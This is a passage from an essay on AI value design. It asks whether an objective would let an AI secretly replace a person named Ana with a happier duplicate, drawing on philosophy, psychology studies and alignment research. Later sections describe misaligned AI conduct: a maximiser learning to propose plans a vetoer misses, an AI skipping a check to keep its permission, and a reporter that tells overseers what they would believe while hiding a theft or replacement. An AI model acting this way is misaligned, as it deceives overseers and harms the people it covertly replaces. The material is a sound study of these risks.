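| Carl's relationship with his wife, at 7 a year | 280 | 280 |
| Carl's relationship with Ana, at 7 a year | 280 | 0 |

The zero depends on the assumptions that the duplicate isn't Ana and that the score is based on the facts. Many databases would lack those facts, because what looks like a name in a record often works as a description, such as "the person who logs in to this account".

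In "Failed Utopia #4-2", a short story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI cares about the role of partner, not the person who fills it. Its maker told it to make people happy and gave it 107 precautions, including a ban on tampering with their minds. It calculates that men and women can't make each other as happy as partners designed for the purpose could. So it sends all the men to Mars, gives each a newly created companion, and sends the women elsewhere with companions of their own. Stephen, who is happily married, wakes up beside a beautiful stranger and wants his wife Helen back. The AI understands that he objects, but it expects people to be considerably happier within about a week.

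Stephen and Helen are both alive, and nobody has deceived Stephen, but a score for the quality of his partnership would go up. A score that named Helen would have counted the separation as a loss. But if Carl and Ana wanted to divorce and marry other people, this kind of score would give the AI a reason to keep them together. Designers would have to let people end their own relationships without letting the AI end them or persuade people to do so.

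### How people react to duplicates

Psychologists have tested some of these reactions by pretending to copy things. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a machine that could supposedly copy any object, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an assistant passed replicas in from behind a screen. A quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the toy or blanket they slept with, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. Children were more willing to accept a copy of an ordinary favourite toy, according to *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008).

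Hood and Bloom also showed six-year-olds a metal goblet. When told it was valuable because of the metal, the children thought a copy was worth as much, but when told it had belonged to the Queen, they thought the original was worth more. An object's history can evidently matter to children even when they can't see any difference between the original and a copy.

Adults in different countries don't always agree about which objects are worth more than an exact duplicate. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Americans gave a celebrity's sweater an average value of about 79 and an identical duplicate about 29. Indian respondents gave them about 60 and 49, a difference that could have been due to chance. Both groups strongly preferred a real moon rock to a copy.

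Grau and Pury asked 162 participants to imagine that an exact duplicate, with the same memories and traits, would replace someone they loved, and that the original would be painlessly destroyed. Participants then rated how appropriate it would be to feel the same way about the duplicate, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). They answered similar questions about a pet, an acquaintance such as a waiter, and a pair of shoes. *Love and Power* (Machery, Grau and Pury, 2020) repeated the study with 715 people.

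| Duplicate of | Mean appropriateness, Grau and Pury | Mean appropriateness, Machery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A loved one | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| A pet | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| An acquaintance | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Shoes | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The studies mainly tested Kraut's comparison with names. Participants read a story in which Gödel stole his famous theorem from a man called Schmidt. They then said whom a speaker means by "Gödel" if the speaker has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. Those who answered that the speaker means the thief, as Kripke's theory predicts, were less willing to accept a duplicate of a loved one. A replication with 387 people in Lithuania found no statistically significant difference, while the larger American study found one of only 0.4 points on the seven-point scale.

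The averages in the table matter more for Ana's case than that difference does. Most people seem to think a duplicate of someone they love calls for different feelings, though answers varied enough that a fair number must agree with Parfit. Some of the resistance may come from doubt that the copy would be exact. Although the story said the duplicate had the same memories and traits, participants in the first study rated the likelihood that it would feel the same way about them at only 4 out of 7. People with more training in philosophy gave higher ratings.

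Children have similar doubts. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom appeared to copy a live hamster. Five- and six-year-olds thought the copy was more likely to share the original's physical traits than its memories. Scientific American reports that about half thought the copy would lack the original's memories, and about 70% did when the experimenters had introduced the first hamster by name. The participants in Grau and Pury's study knew that someone would destroy the original, so some of them may have been reacting to the killing. These results are therefore good evidence that people don't treat loved ones as interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they would still object if they really believed the copy was perfect.

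### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Companies already sell chatbots that imitate people who have died, usually language models trained on the person's messages and other writing. One company, YOV, tells customers that "you never have to say goodbye". Unlike Carl, the customers know the person is dead.

Such a bot resembles the empty imitation more than the duplicate. Campbell and colleagues argue that it can't be the dead person on either of the main views of identity. It isn't physically continuous with her, and it probably lacks beliefs and desires that are really about anything, so it has no psychology to continue hers. A convincing conversation is poor evidence to the contrary. Karpus and Strasser describe a replica of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, made with his consent using GPT-3, an early language model. Experts found it difficult to tell its answers from his, and people outside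 philosophy did no better than chance. Karpus and Strasser are more open to some replica extending a person's life in a sense, even if it wasn't that person.

Campbell and colleagues also ask whether a relationship with a bot could be as good as the original. They imagine May, whose friend Jay laughs, sympathises and goes hiking with her but has no experiences. Most people would rather have a friend who actually liked them. They list what makes close relationships valuable in themselves, including mutual understanding, affection, trust and a voluntary commitment to stay. Neither Jay nor a bot can provide any of these.

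Ana's duplicate can provide nearly everything on the list. She understands Carl, cares about him and wants to stay. A designer who turned the list into a relationship score would have a good reason to rank the imitation below Ana, but no such reason to rank the duplicate below her.

### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G.A. Cohen thought we have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, he distinguishes valuing a thing for the value it contains from valuing that particular thing. Someone who cares only about the value things contain would destroy a good painting whenever that made room for a slightly better one. Cohen thought this attitude misses something about the painting. He also recognised personal value, which a thing has for someone because of their special connection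 with it, as Ana has for Carl.

A large enough improvement can outweigh Cohen's bias towards existing things. If the bias is worth *b* points, it rules out the new person when *b* is above 40. A duplicate who saves nothing offers no improvement, so even a tiny bias is enough to keep Ana. If the duplicate saves resources worth 20 points, *b* has to be above 20 to keep her.

This reason doesn't require Ana to be worse off. The painting isn't harmed by its destruction, and Cohen's argument would still apply to Ana even if Epicurus was right that death harms nobody. The argument doesn't depend on Carl either, so it would also protect a hermit. But it treats killing Ana as the loss of a valuable thing, which seems to leave out much of what is wrong with killing her. It may also stop protecting her if the AI makes the duplicate first and keeps both women alive for a year. Both then exist and are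 valuable, so a preference for what exists gives the AI no reason to choose Ana.

Utilitarians can reply to the charge that they treat people as fungible, or interchangeable. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) describes Connie, who has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people. Their lives would add the same amount to total wellbeing, so she feels indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. That attitude is clearly wrong, but Chappell argues that utilitarians needn't share it, because they can regard each person's happiness as a separate good instead of a contribution to a total. Connie should then feel torn. Similarly, someone who loves every painting in a collection might smother a fire with one of them to save five others, but would still regret losing it.

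The reply refutes the claim that utilitarians can't value individuals. It also applies to Ana if the duplicate is a different person, because her 280 points and the duplicate's 280 are then separate goods, and the loss of hers is regrettable for her sake. However, the two options still have equal totals, and the new person still scores 40 points higher. Chappell's utilitarian and Connie disagree about how to feel, but they rank the outcomes the same way. An AI that maximises the total acts on the ranking, so valuing Ana separately won't stop it from replacing her.

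## Prohibiting replacement, or asking the people who exist now

An AI can rank Ana's replacement higher and still leave her alone if a rule forbids killing her regardless of the ranking. Philosophers call such a rule a constraint. It prohibits a kind of act even when the act would do more good. Most people already accept one, since they think a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to save five others with her organs. Another approach lets the AI act on its ranking, but bases the ranking on how people alive now respond to a full description of what the AI would do.

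### Constraints that give way and constraints that don't

Enough happy newcomers could outweigh even Ana's strong interest in living, so McMahan relies on a constraint against killing people unless they have made themselves liable to be killed, as an attacker might. He concludes that this constraint, together with the priority he gives to existing people's interests, makes persons "never in practice replaceable". But he thinks no constraint is absolute, and that extreme conditions might justify an exception.

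Suppose the constraint stops applying when killing Ana would gain more than a million points. That would take 3,126 new people at 320 points each, and the food and housing Ana uses could never support so many. McMahan's claim about practice therefore seems to hold as long as the newcomers are human.

It is less safe if they are digital. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and they describe nine ways a conscious machine might become one. It might think thousands of times faster than we do, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Its designers could leave out the boredom that dulls human pleasures, or give it wishes that are trivial to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. Some of these ways matter only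 under particular theories of wellbeing, but together they make super-beneficiaries possible under most popular theories.

In one of their illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy that keeps Ana alive for 40 years would support 4,800 years of digital life, worth 33,600 points even if those minds were no happier than she is. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, imagines a bigger difference, where the resources that make 100 humans happy could make a million super-beneficiaries ten times happier. Ana's share would then support 10,000 of them at 70 points a year each, or 28 million points over 40 years. A constraint with a limit of a million would no longer protect her.

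*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, yet count rapid copying as a way to produce them, even though copying only increases the number of beings. The difference between one super-beneficiary and many copies matters to anyone who thinks that many separate gains cannot add up to justify a death. Such a person could refuse to trade Ana for 10,000 happy minds, but would need another reason to refuse to trade her for a single mind with 28 million points.

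Barrington proposes constraints that no amount of value can outweigh. An AI with these constraints compares acts by how well they respect its duties, and uses value only to break ties.

| What the AI does | Duty score | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Ana alone | 0 | 560 |
| Kills her and creates the new person | −1 | 600 |
| Kills her and creates 10,000 super-beneficiaries | −1 | About 28 million |

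The AI leaves Ana alone whatever the figure in the last column, even if it believes that the replacements would be more valuable. Barrington thinks this is an advantage over training an AI to believe that some group of humans is worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries. If that belief is false, a capable system may find evidence against it and drop it. If the designers make the belief too strong to drop, it will distort the AI's other beliefs. The AI might look for whatever makes humans so special, settle on their DNA, and replace us with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings, which could include Ana's empty imitation.

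This is a good argument against planting false beliefs, but it doesn't show that every objective favouring existing people involves them. A designer could give extra weight to harm without telling the AI anything untrue about who is happier. The better reason for an absolute rule is that, whatever finite weight harm is given, enough super-beneficiaries would outweigh it.

Even people who think the total rule is correct have a reason to want the constraint. Barrington points out that an AI that aims to commit mass murder is much more likely to be faulty than right. The same reasoning applies to one victim. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that killing Ana is what we should want, and a 1 in 100 chance that a fault makes the AI aim to kill her. If we then learn that the AI aims to kill her, and these are the only explanations, the chance of a fault is about 99%.

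Barrington suggests building such a system by joining a *maximiser*, which looks for the most valuable plan, to a *vetoer*, which blocks plans that carry too great a risk of violating a duty. The maximiser can carry out only the plans that the vetoer allows, so it should learn to stop proposing forbidden ones. But it could also learn to propose plans whose faults the vetoer misses. Barrington admits that a badly worded rule leaves loopholes, and gives the example of an AI that is forbidden to kill people but makes them so miserable that they kill themselves.

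One advantage of separating the rule from the goal is that many systems can use the same rule. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) treats human rights as limits on how an AI pursues some other goal, such as cleaning a house without injuring visitors. Regulators could then set one standard for cleaning robots and an AI that manages a nation's wellbeing, and engineers could test the same safeguards in both.

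### How much risk of killing is allowed?

A rule against any risk of killing would stop an AI from doing almost anything. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, observes that every action affects many later events, some of which will involve harm in expectation. But a rule that forbade only actions certain to kill would allow an AI to do something with a 99% chance of killing Ana.

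Barrington's solution is to calculate the expected violation and round it. Suppose killing one person counts as 1 and the AI rounds to the nearest 0.02. A treatment for Ana's migraines with a 0.5% risk of killing her has an expected violation of 0.005, which rounds to zero, so the AI may weigh the risk against the benefit. A 0.5% risk of killing a billion people has an expected violation of 5 million, so the AI must avoid that risk.

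An AI that aimed to kill Ana could exploit the rounding by giving her 200 such treatments, which would have about a 63% chance of killing her. Barrington would prevent this by rounding more finely as the risks add up. That works for one patient, but it is awkward for a system with 100 million users, where a one-in-a-million risk of death to each user would cause 100 deaths on average. Adding up those risks might force the system to shut down a useful service, while treating each user separately would let it take dangerous actions if the risk were spread over enough people.

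Another of Barrington's examples shows that, if small risks are rounded to zero, someone who lacks information may have to do what he should not do if he knew the facts. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber with exactly one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but if he doesn't pull it, many other people will die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only scare her. A 1% risk is small enough to round to zero, so with enough lives at stake Ronnie should pull the trigger. But if he knew which chamber was loaded, he should not pull it in either case, because he would either murder Amber or frighten her for nothing.

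Barrington regards this as a reasonable result of caring about duties as well as outcomes. But it gives Ronnie a reason not to look inside the gun, since looking could only take away his permission to fire. An AI with the same rule could have a reason to skip the scan that would reveal whether a treatment will kill Ana.

### Floors and vetoes

Ruan (2026) applies a similar idea to wellbeing itself in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, a paper about an economy in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do much of the valuable thinking people do now. Ruan argues that objectives for such an economy need "floors, and veto conditions, not only weighted sums". Institutions may trade one good for another above a floor, but below it, extra entertainment or convenience cannot automatically make up for coercion or the loss of basic health.

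Whether a floor protects Ana depends on what it measures. A floor of 5 points a year for everyone alive would allow the AI to replace her, because she has 7 until she dies and the new person has 8. A floor of 300 points per lifetime would forbid killing her at 40, when she has had 280, but not at 43, when she has had 301. Ruan also proposes floors for *agency*, which include meaningful consent, a way out and an appeal to a human being. Killing Ana in her sleep would breach these floors at any age.

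Ruan lists four ways to enforce a floor: a hard limit, absolute priority, a veto, or a steep penalty. The penalty is the weakest, because losing a million points would not deter an AI that stood to gain 28 million. As with Return on Flourishing, Ruan advises against using the theory as a model's only reward, and wants people to control the weights and thresholds.

At first the floors would cover only human beings and the natural systems they depend on, but Ruan would revise this given credible evidence that machines had welfare. The floors might then forbid the owner of a digital mind from deleting it and immediately running the newest edition on the same hardware, a practice that Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could make common. The same thing happens to Ana, except that her replacement is kept secret.

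### Replacement without a killing

An AI can replace Ana without killing her if it waits for her to die. Suppose the system that monitors her health detects that her heart is failing. A call to her doctor would save her, but the system doesn't make it. She dies, and the new person is in her bed by morning. The system has gained 40 points, and if it has Ronnie's duties, it has done nothing forbidden.

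McMahan's view handles this case better, because on it the reason to save Ana is stronger than the reason to create one happier woman. But 10,000 super-beneficiaries might still outweigh her, and the constraint doesn't apply because nobody kills her. The designers could add a duty to rescue. An absolute duty to save everyone would use up all the AI's resources, so they would probably limit it to people in the AI's care or to rescues that require few resources.

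A limited duty would not cover every way of letting people die. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone an equal basic income, including digital minds that copy themselves rapidly. As the digital minds multiply, each share shrinks until a human like Ana can no longer live on it. Nobody has attacked Ana, and the government has followed a principle of equal treatment that many people accept.

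A slower method requires no early deaths. Everyone alive lives to old age, no more human children are born, and the AI creates a super-beneficiary whenever somebody dies. Ana gets her full 560 points. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, defends an "equivalence view", on which human extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of dying out is bad. On this view, extinction that involves no suffering or premature death, as when everyone freely decides not to have children, is not bad.

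Torres quotes Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose version is based on what people could reasonably reject. She holds that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive at the time. Sidgwick, by contrast, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". His utilitarian theory still gives little reason to object to this kind of replacement, because he wanted as much happiness as possible and super-beneficiaries would supply more of it than our descendants could.

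Most people's answer will depend on why the births stopped. If the AI secretly made everyone infertile, it would wrong those who wanted children, and a constraint against serious bodily harm would forbid it. If people simply lost interest in having children, a rule against killing would not apply.

If designers widened the rule to cover all harm without consent, an AI that took it seriously could bring about the gradual extinction they were trying to prevent. D'Alessandro warns that some moral theories built around avoiding harm or obtaining consent lead to anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. They do so because every child will suffer at some point and nobody can ask its permission beforehand. D'Alessandro concludes that an AI with respectable moral rules may still be dangerous, and that safety should come first when the risk is catastrophic.

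Suppose the AI explains the whole plan to Ana, and she agrees to die so that a happier woman can take her place. If the constraint exists to protect her control over her own life, her agreement seems to lift it. A rule that ignored consent would protect her, but it would also forbid assisted dying for a patient in agony. Even with Ana's consent, the AI would be deceiving Carl, who hasn't agreed to the plan. Ana also has to agree without pressure or manipulation, and unlike most people who consent to something, she can't change her mind afterwards.

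### Scoring an outcome by how people respond today

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, try to build such objections into the score. They discuss "perverse instantiation", in which an AI achieves its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. An AI told to make us smile, for instance, might paralyse our faces into permanent grins. A richer definition of wellbeing would rule that out, since people with paralysed faces would lack relationships and achievements. But an AI told to make all people flourish might still carry out a secret genocide until the few people left in future generations, who know nothing about it, all flourish.

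This is quiet replacement on a larger scale, although the victims' places may stay empty. Aliman and Kester say the goal goes wrong because its writers frame it as if they were remote observers. It measures the wellbeing of whoever lives in the future and leaves out the horror its writers feel when they imagine the plan. Aliman and Kester call this the "perspectival fallacy".

In augmented utilitarianism, the score depends on the whole transition, from the starting point through the action to the outcome, and on the people who are judging it:

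- ordinary utilitarian score = U(outcome)
- augmented score = U(starting point, action, outcome, people judging)

Ana's killing is part of the action, so it can lower the score even if everyone surveyed later is cheerful. The AI also gains nothing by hiding the plan from future people, because only the responses of people told about it beforehand count. This approach improves on a report score, and it doesn't depend on proving Epicurus wrong, since people can object to a killing whether or not they think death harms the victim.

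Aliman and Kester offer the framework as a technical method for working out what a society should want an AI to do, given the society's goals. They don't claim that people's responses make an act right. They also accept that nobody could collect responses to every possible future, so the score would always be an approximation.

### What the judges know

Suppose 1,000 residents of Ana's town rate some plans from 0 to 10.

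| Description | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Ana lives to 80, as happy as she is now | 7 |
| For the next 40 years, the woman in Ana's house is happier than Ana is now | 8 |
| An AI kills Ana in her sleep, and a happier woman secretly takes her place | 1 |

The last two descriptions can both be true of the same plan. If the residents read only the vaguer one, the AI will prefer to replace Ana. Aliman and Kester's method rules out that description because it omits the action. But because people are poor at predicting how they will feel, Aliman and Kester also suggest letting them try out possible futures in virtual reality and measuring how they respond. This could omit the action again.

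If Carl tried out his future with the new person, he would have a pleasant breakfast with a woman who seemed to be Ana. The better the simulation, the less he would find to object to, and the result would be close to a state score. To object, he would have to know during the simulation that Ana was dead. He would not know this in the real future, so his distress would be a judgement about the plan rather than a prediction of how he would feel. Aliman and Kester need such judgements to count even when they don't match anyone's later experience. All of this also assumes that the AI describes its plans truthfully.

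### Whose responses count

If the score adds up everyone's responses, a majority can sacrifice Ana. Suppose replacing her would save enough money to build a swimming pool. If 999 residents rate the plan one point higher than leaving her alone, and Ana rates it ten points lower, the plan wins by 989 points. Most people would probably be too horrified to favour replacing a neighbour, but they might favour replacing a prisoner or a foreigner. Giving Ana a veto would solve this, but a veto is a constraint, so the responses alone would no longer decide the outcome.

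Views also differ between societies. Aliman and Kester cite the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident and found substantial differences between cultures. Whether an AI replaced Ana might therefore depend on which country it consulted.

The score can also depend on when the AI asks. The paper compares a population of 10 billion people with excellent lives and one of 10,000 billion whose lives are barely acceptable. Most of us prefer the smaller population. But people already living in a world like the larger one might find moving to the smaller one repugnant, because it could involve a genocide. Aliman and Kester argue that rankings of this kind escape Arrhenius's impossibility theorem about populations because they depend on the mental states of those doing the ranking. But this also means the ranking can change whenever the population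 does.

After Ana was replaced, the new person would be one of the people whose opinions the AI counts. If the AI asked her whether it should have left Ana alone, she might well say no, since she would not otherwise exist. Her answer would come too late to justify the killing, but it would affect the next decision. An AI that could create a million grateful minds before each survey would soon get whatever answers its plans required. The designers could prevent this by counting only people who were alive before the AI began planning.

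### Whether present people may bind future ones

Limiting the judges to people alive today would give them a say over outcomes that a rule against killing allows, such as the gradual disappearance of humanity. If most of them hated the idea, the AI would not pursue it, even though nobody would die early. But this would leave out the future people who had to live with the results. Present people might approve the energy policy in Arrhenius's example, and its distant victims would count only as much as present people cared about them.

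The people who exist now may also be wrong. Shulman and Bostrom warn that anyone defending special privileges for humans over digital minds should remember that people once used similar positions to justify oppressing other humans. Our descendants might come to agree with Parfit that an exact duplicate is as good as survival, and want to replace themselves whenever they fall ill. A permanent score based on today's responses would stop them.

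Aliman and Kester would avoid this by updating the score as society and science change. Later generations could then correct our mistakes, but the AI could also reach a forbidden result in small steps. It could make only changes that people accepted, wait until they were used to them, and then ask again. Each generation would judge from a slightly different starting point, and none would have approved all the changes together.

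Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that would settle part of the question in advance, much like leaving one galaxy to the people alive today. Humans would get 0.01% of all resources, and the other 99.99% would go to "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans do. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and since digital minds could create enormous wealth, ordinary humans might find the deal at least 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves. The agreement would be hard to maintain once digital minds greatly outnumbered humans.

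One answer Shulman and Bostrom consider is to design the new minds so that they want to respect human rights. Designing a child's wishes this way would trouble many people, but Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds may be different. Programmers have to give them some preferences, and could perhaps do so without creating the inner conflict a human might suffer. Whoever controlled the design could use the same method to create minds that approved of replacing Ana, so the builders' plans would still need a constraint.

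## Scoring facts that observations cannot settle

Most rules that would protect Ana refer to her as an individual. A constraint forbids killing her, and a penalty for harm depends on what she loses. To apply either rule, an AI has to know whether the woman at breakfast is still Ana. Survey answers and sensor readings can't settle that, because an objective based on them gives the same score to any two worlds that produce the same observations. So even designers who have found the right values must make the AI's objective depend on a fact that observations can't reveal.

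The designers have to define "the same person" in terms of the AI's own model of the world, and separately get the AI to apply that definition honestly. If the AI's definition of Ana is "the woman who lives at this address and answers to that name", it can replace her and honestly report that Ana is well. Even with a perfect definition, an AI that has learned to tell people what they expect to hear will give the same report.

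### Snapshots and histories

Economists often value a policy by working out how well a country is doing in each year and then combining the yearly figures. Broome, in *The value of living longer*, calls this the snapshot approach and contrasts it with valuing each person's whole life first. If G is the overall value, the two approaches are:

- snapshots: G = v(v₁(everyone in year 1), v₂(everyone in year 2), …)
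- whole lives: G = v(v₁(all of person 1's years), v₂(all of person 2's years), …)

The snapshot approach does not account for how long each person lives. In Arrhenius's choice between extending lives and replacing people, every snapshot is the same in both outcomes, so they tie. Broome points out that anyone who accepts such a tie must also accept that nothing is lost when a person dies and a new one with the same wellbeing takes her place. This applies to Ana and the exact duplicate, since both score 7 every year.

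If the duplicate matches Ana atom for atom, nothing about the woman in the kitchen on a given morning shows whether she is Ana, because the difference lies in what happened the night before. Designers therefore couldn't save the snapshot approach by naming Ana in it and awarding points for every year she is alive.

Another idea is to count the length of a person's life as part of her wellbeing in each year. Broome tests this on two imaginary countries in which exactly two people are alive at any time, all equally well off. In the first, everyone lives for two years. In the second, one of the two always has a three-year life and the other a one-year life. The lifespans of the people alive add up to four years at any time in both countries, so the countries tie. But every six years, six people live in the first country and eight in the second, so lives in the second are shorter on average.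 The yearly totals don't reflect this because people who live longer are counted in more years.

The philosopher Iwao Hirose has suggested recording the loss at the moment of death. Broome, in *Population, separability, and discounting*, objects that this counts the loss twice. If Ana dies at 40 and nobody replaces her, the total already falls from 560 to 280 because her later years are missing. Subtracting another 280 for her death brings it to 0.

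The double counting can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Ana has an illness that would make each of her remaining 40 years worth −1. Her lifetime welfare would be 240 if she lived on and 280 if she died now, so dying now would be better for her. But if the AI subtracts 280 for the healthy years she might have had, dying now scores 0, which is less than 240, so the AI keeps her alive to suffer.

Designers who want to give harm extra weight may deliberately count it twice, as the comparative-harm rule does. That rule avoids Broome's result because it is limited to the lives Ana could really have had, and the best of those lives ends at 40 in this case.

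An entry for Ana's death therefore depends on her life up to that point and on what the AI could have done instead. If we assume that the duplicate is not Ana, a history that protects her would have to record facts like these:

| What the history records | Ana lives to 80 | An exact duplicate takes over at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare in each year | 7 | 7 |
| Which years belong to one life | One life of 80 years | Two lives of 40 years |
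| How Ana's life ended | Natural causes at 80 | The AI killed her at 40 |
| Why the woman at breakfast resembles Ana | She is Ana, one day older | The AI made her to match |

A series of snapshots can capture only the first row, and more camera footage wouldn't capture the others. The history has to describe the world as the AI understands it, including what the AI did that night.

### Finding Ana in the AI's model

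An AI's model of the world may not contain anything labelled "Ana". *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on AI alignment, starts from the fact that people care about things they never observe directly. We infer trees, cars and other people from light and sound, using a mental model of the world. An AI may have a different model that predicts events better. Using ours would make its predictions worse, but if it uses its own, someone has to work out which of its variables correspond to the things we care about. Sometimes no variable does, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts.

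The essay is more hopeful about concepts such as "tree". Trees form a pattern that any good predictor would learn, since examining one tree tells you about others. A person is a similar pattern, because Ana's past helps predict what she will do tomorrow. But her past predicts her exact duplicate's behavior equally well, so an AI that sorted the world purely by what helps prediction might use one concept for both women.

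Gradual replacement makes the definition even harder to write. Suppose the AI divides Ana's brain into 100 parts and replaces one each night with an artificial part that does the same job. Every morning, 99 of the parts are the same as the day before. If a person survives any night that leaves at least 95% of her brain unchanged, Ana is still alive after 100 nights, when none of her original brain is left. If she survives only while most of her original brain remains, she dies on the fiftieth night, though that night's change was no bigger than the others. A definition that allowed no replacement would count everyone as dead, because living bodies constantly renew their material. Philosophical theories of identity differ on which changes matter.

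*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), suggests a way to avoid choosing. Suppose someone secretly replaces a chair, one tiny piece at a time, between 7:05 and 7:06. People may disagree about whether it is the same chair. But it looks the same because someone chose matching pieces, and it would clearly be false to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The report applies the same reasoning to people, so an AI should be able to distinguish a normal person who hasn't changed much since yesterday from a doppelganger whom a kidnapper has put in her place.

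An objective could therefore penalise any history in which the ordinary explanation for Ana's appearance and behaviour is false. It would penalise replacing her with the exact duplicate, even if Parfit was right about survival, and it would penalise the nightly replacements from the first night. It would also penalise a brain implant that controls epilepsy, so the designers would have to make an exception for changes that a patient understood and agreed to.

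Christiano and colleagues think that honest answers to plain questions of this kind might be enough to make powerful AI safe. They argue that something has already gone wrong once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, and that people who stay safe can settle the harder questions later.

They don't expect such answers to reveal changes for which people have no concepts. They would accept "it was random" as an explanation if tiny machines in Bob's brain made him say "7" when someone asked for a random number, because people have no better explanation in mind. But if the machines made him say that Paris is the capital of France, "he said it because he learned it at school" would be a false explanation. By this standard, an honest AI might not mention machines that slowly influenced the choices Ana had always seemed to make at random.

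### The truth and what a watcher would believe

Even with a good definition, the AI has to report what it knows. In the main example from the 2021 report, an AI guards a diamond by choosing sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. It predicts what a camera will show after each sequence, and people judge whether the predicted picture looks good. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training the AI to tell us what it knows in cases like this. Similarly, an AI that plans to replace Ana has to represent the replacement to carry it out.

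An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions. The designers train it on cases where people know the answer and hope it will be honest in the others. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts what the AI's model represents into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the same footage.

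| Who is at breakfast? | Can people check? | Direct translator: is it Ana? | Human simulator: is it Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger who looks nothing like her | Yes | No | No |
| The new person, playing Ana flawlessly | No | No | Yes |

The first two rows can appear in the training data with reliable labels, and both reporters get them right. The designers care about the third row, where the reporters disagree. Adding thousands of examples like the first two would not solve the problem.

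In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for solving this problem. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, and describes counterexamples to all the main families of ideas. One idea was to reward reporters that give different answers about worlds that look the same on camera, but a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

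Another idea was to penalise answers that change abruptly. Suppose that in a series of thefts, the thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, faster each time. A direct translator would answer every time that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator's answer would change suddenly once the screen went up too fast for the camera to record. The penalty seems to favour honesty, but it works only if small changes inside the AI correspond to small changes in the world. If the AI stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning.

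### The 2026 theorem on honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that no training method that relies only on feedback about an AI's behaviour is certain to make the AI honest. They define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most likely, given what it has observed. An honest answer can therefore be false, just as a football referee can make an honest error by trusting a mistaken linesman.

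The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The evaluator who rewards the AI's answers makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations.
- The training method is indifferent between all AIs that earn the highest expected reward in training, so for all the developers know it could produce any of them.
- The AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and every question refers clearly to one of them.
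- The AI is not mistaken about what it observes.

The proof compares two possible goals. Let Y be the true answer to "Is this Ana?" and E the evaluator's answer. One goal gives the AI a point for the answer most likely to equal Y, and the other gives it a point for matching E. In training, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals. An AI that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore earns the highest possible reward in training, and a training method that is indifferent between top-scoring AIs might produce it. Outside training, the evaluator is wrong in some situation, such as when Ana's replacement comes down to breakfast. The honest answer is then "no", but this AI says "yes" because the evaluator does.

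The theorem relies mostly on the assumption of indifference, and a sceptic could say that this assumption nearly contains the conclusion. The theorem is still useful because it shows that perfect feedback is not enough, so a solution has to change something else about the training to favour honest AIs. Honesty remains uncertain even though the theorem also assumes shared variables, which amounts to supposing that the designers have already defined Ana in the AI's terms.

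A companion theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes during training. Suppose they ask 1,000 questions about who is in the house and get five wrong, each time because a visitor knew Ana's childhood nickname. An honest AI that knows the truth earns 995 points, while one that predicts the evaluators' answers earns 1,000. In such cases, every AI that earns the highest reward is dishonest. The theorem requires extra technical conditions, including that the AI's answers affect nothing else the reward depends on. If the mistakes are unpredictable, an honest AI may still earn the highest reward.

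Friedl and colleagues require only a single best guess, which would not be enough for an objective that has to protect Ana. If the AI thought there was a 60% chance that the woman was Ana, its honest answer would be "yes". A score that treated this answer as certain would leave out the 40% chance that Ana was dead. The designers would also need honest probabilities.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest AI is, so methods that only make honesty more likely could still be worthwhile. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), developers tell a model during training how good the oversight is, varying it from weak to strong, and in use ask it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. They hope the model has learned what better oversight would reveal and will apply this to cases people can't check.

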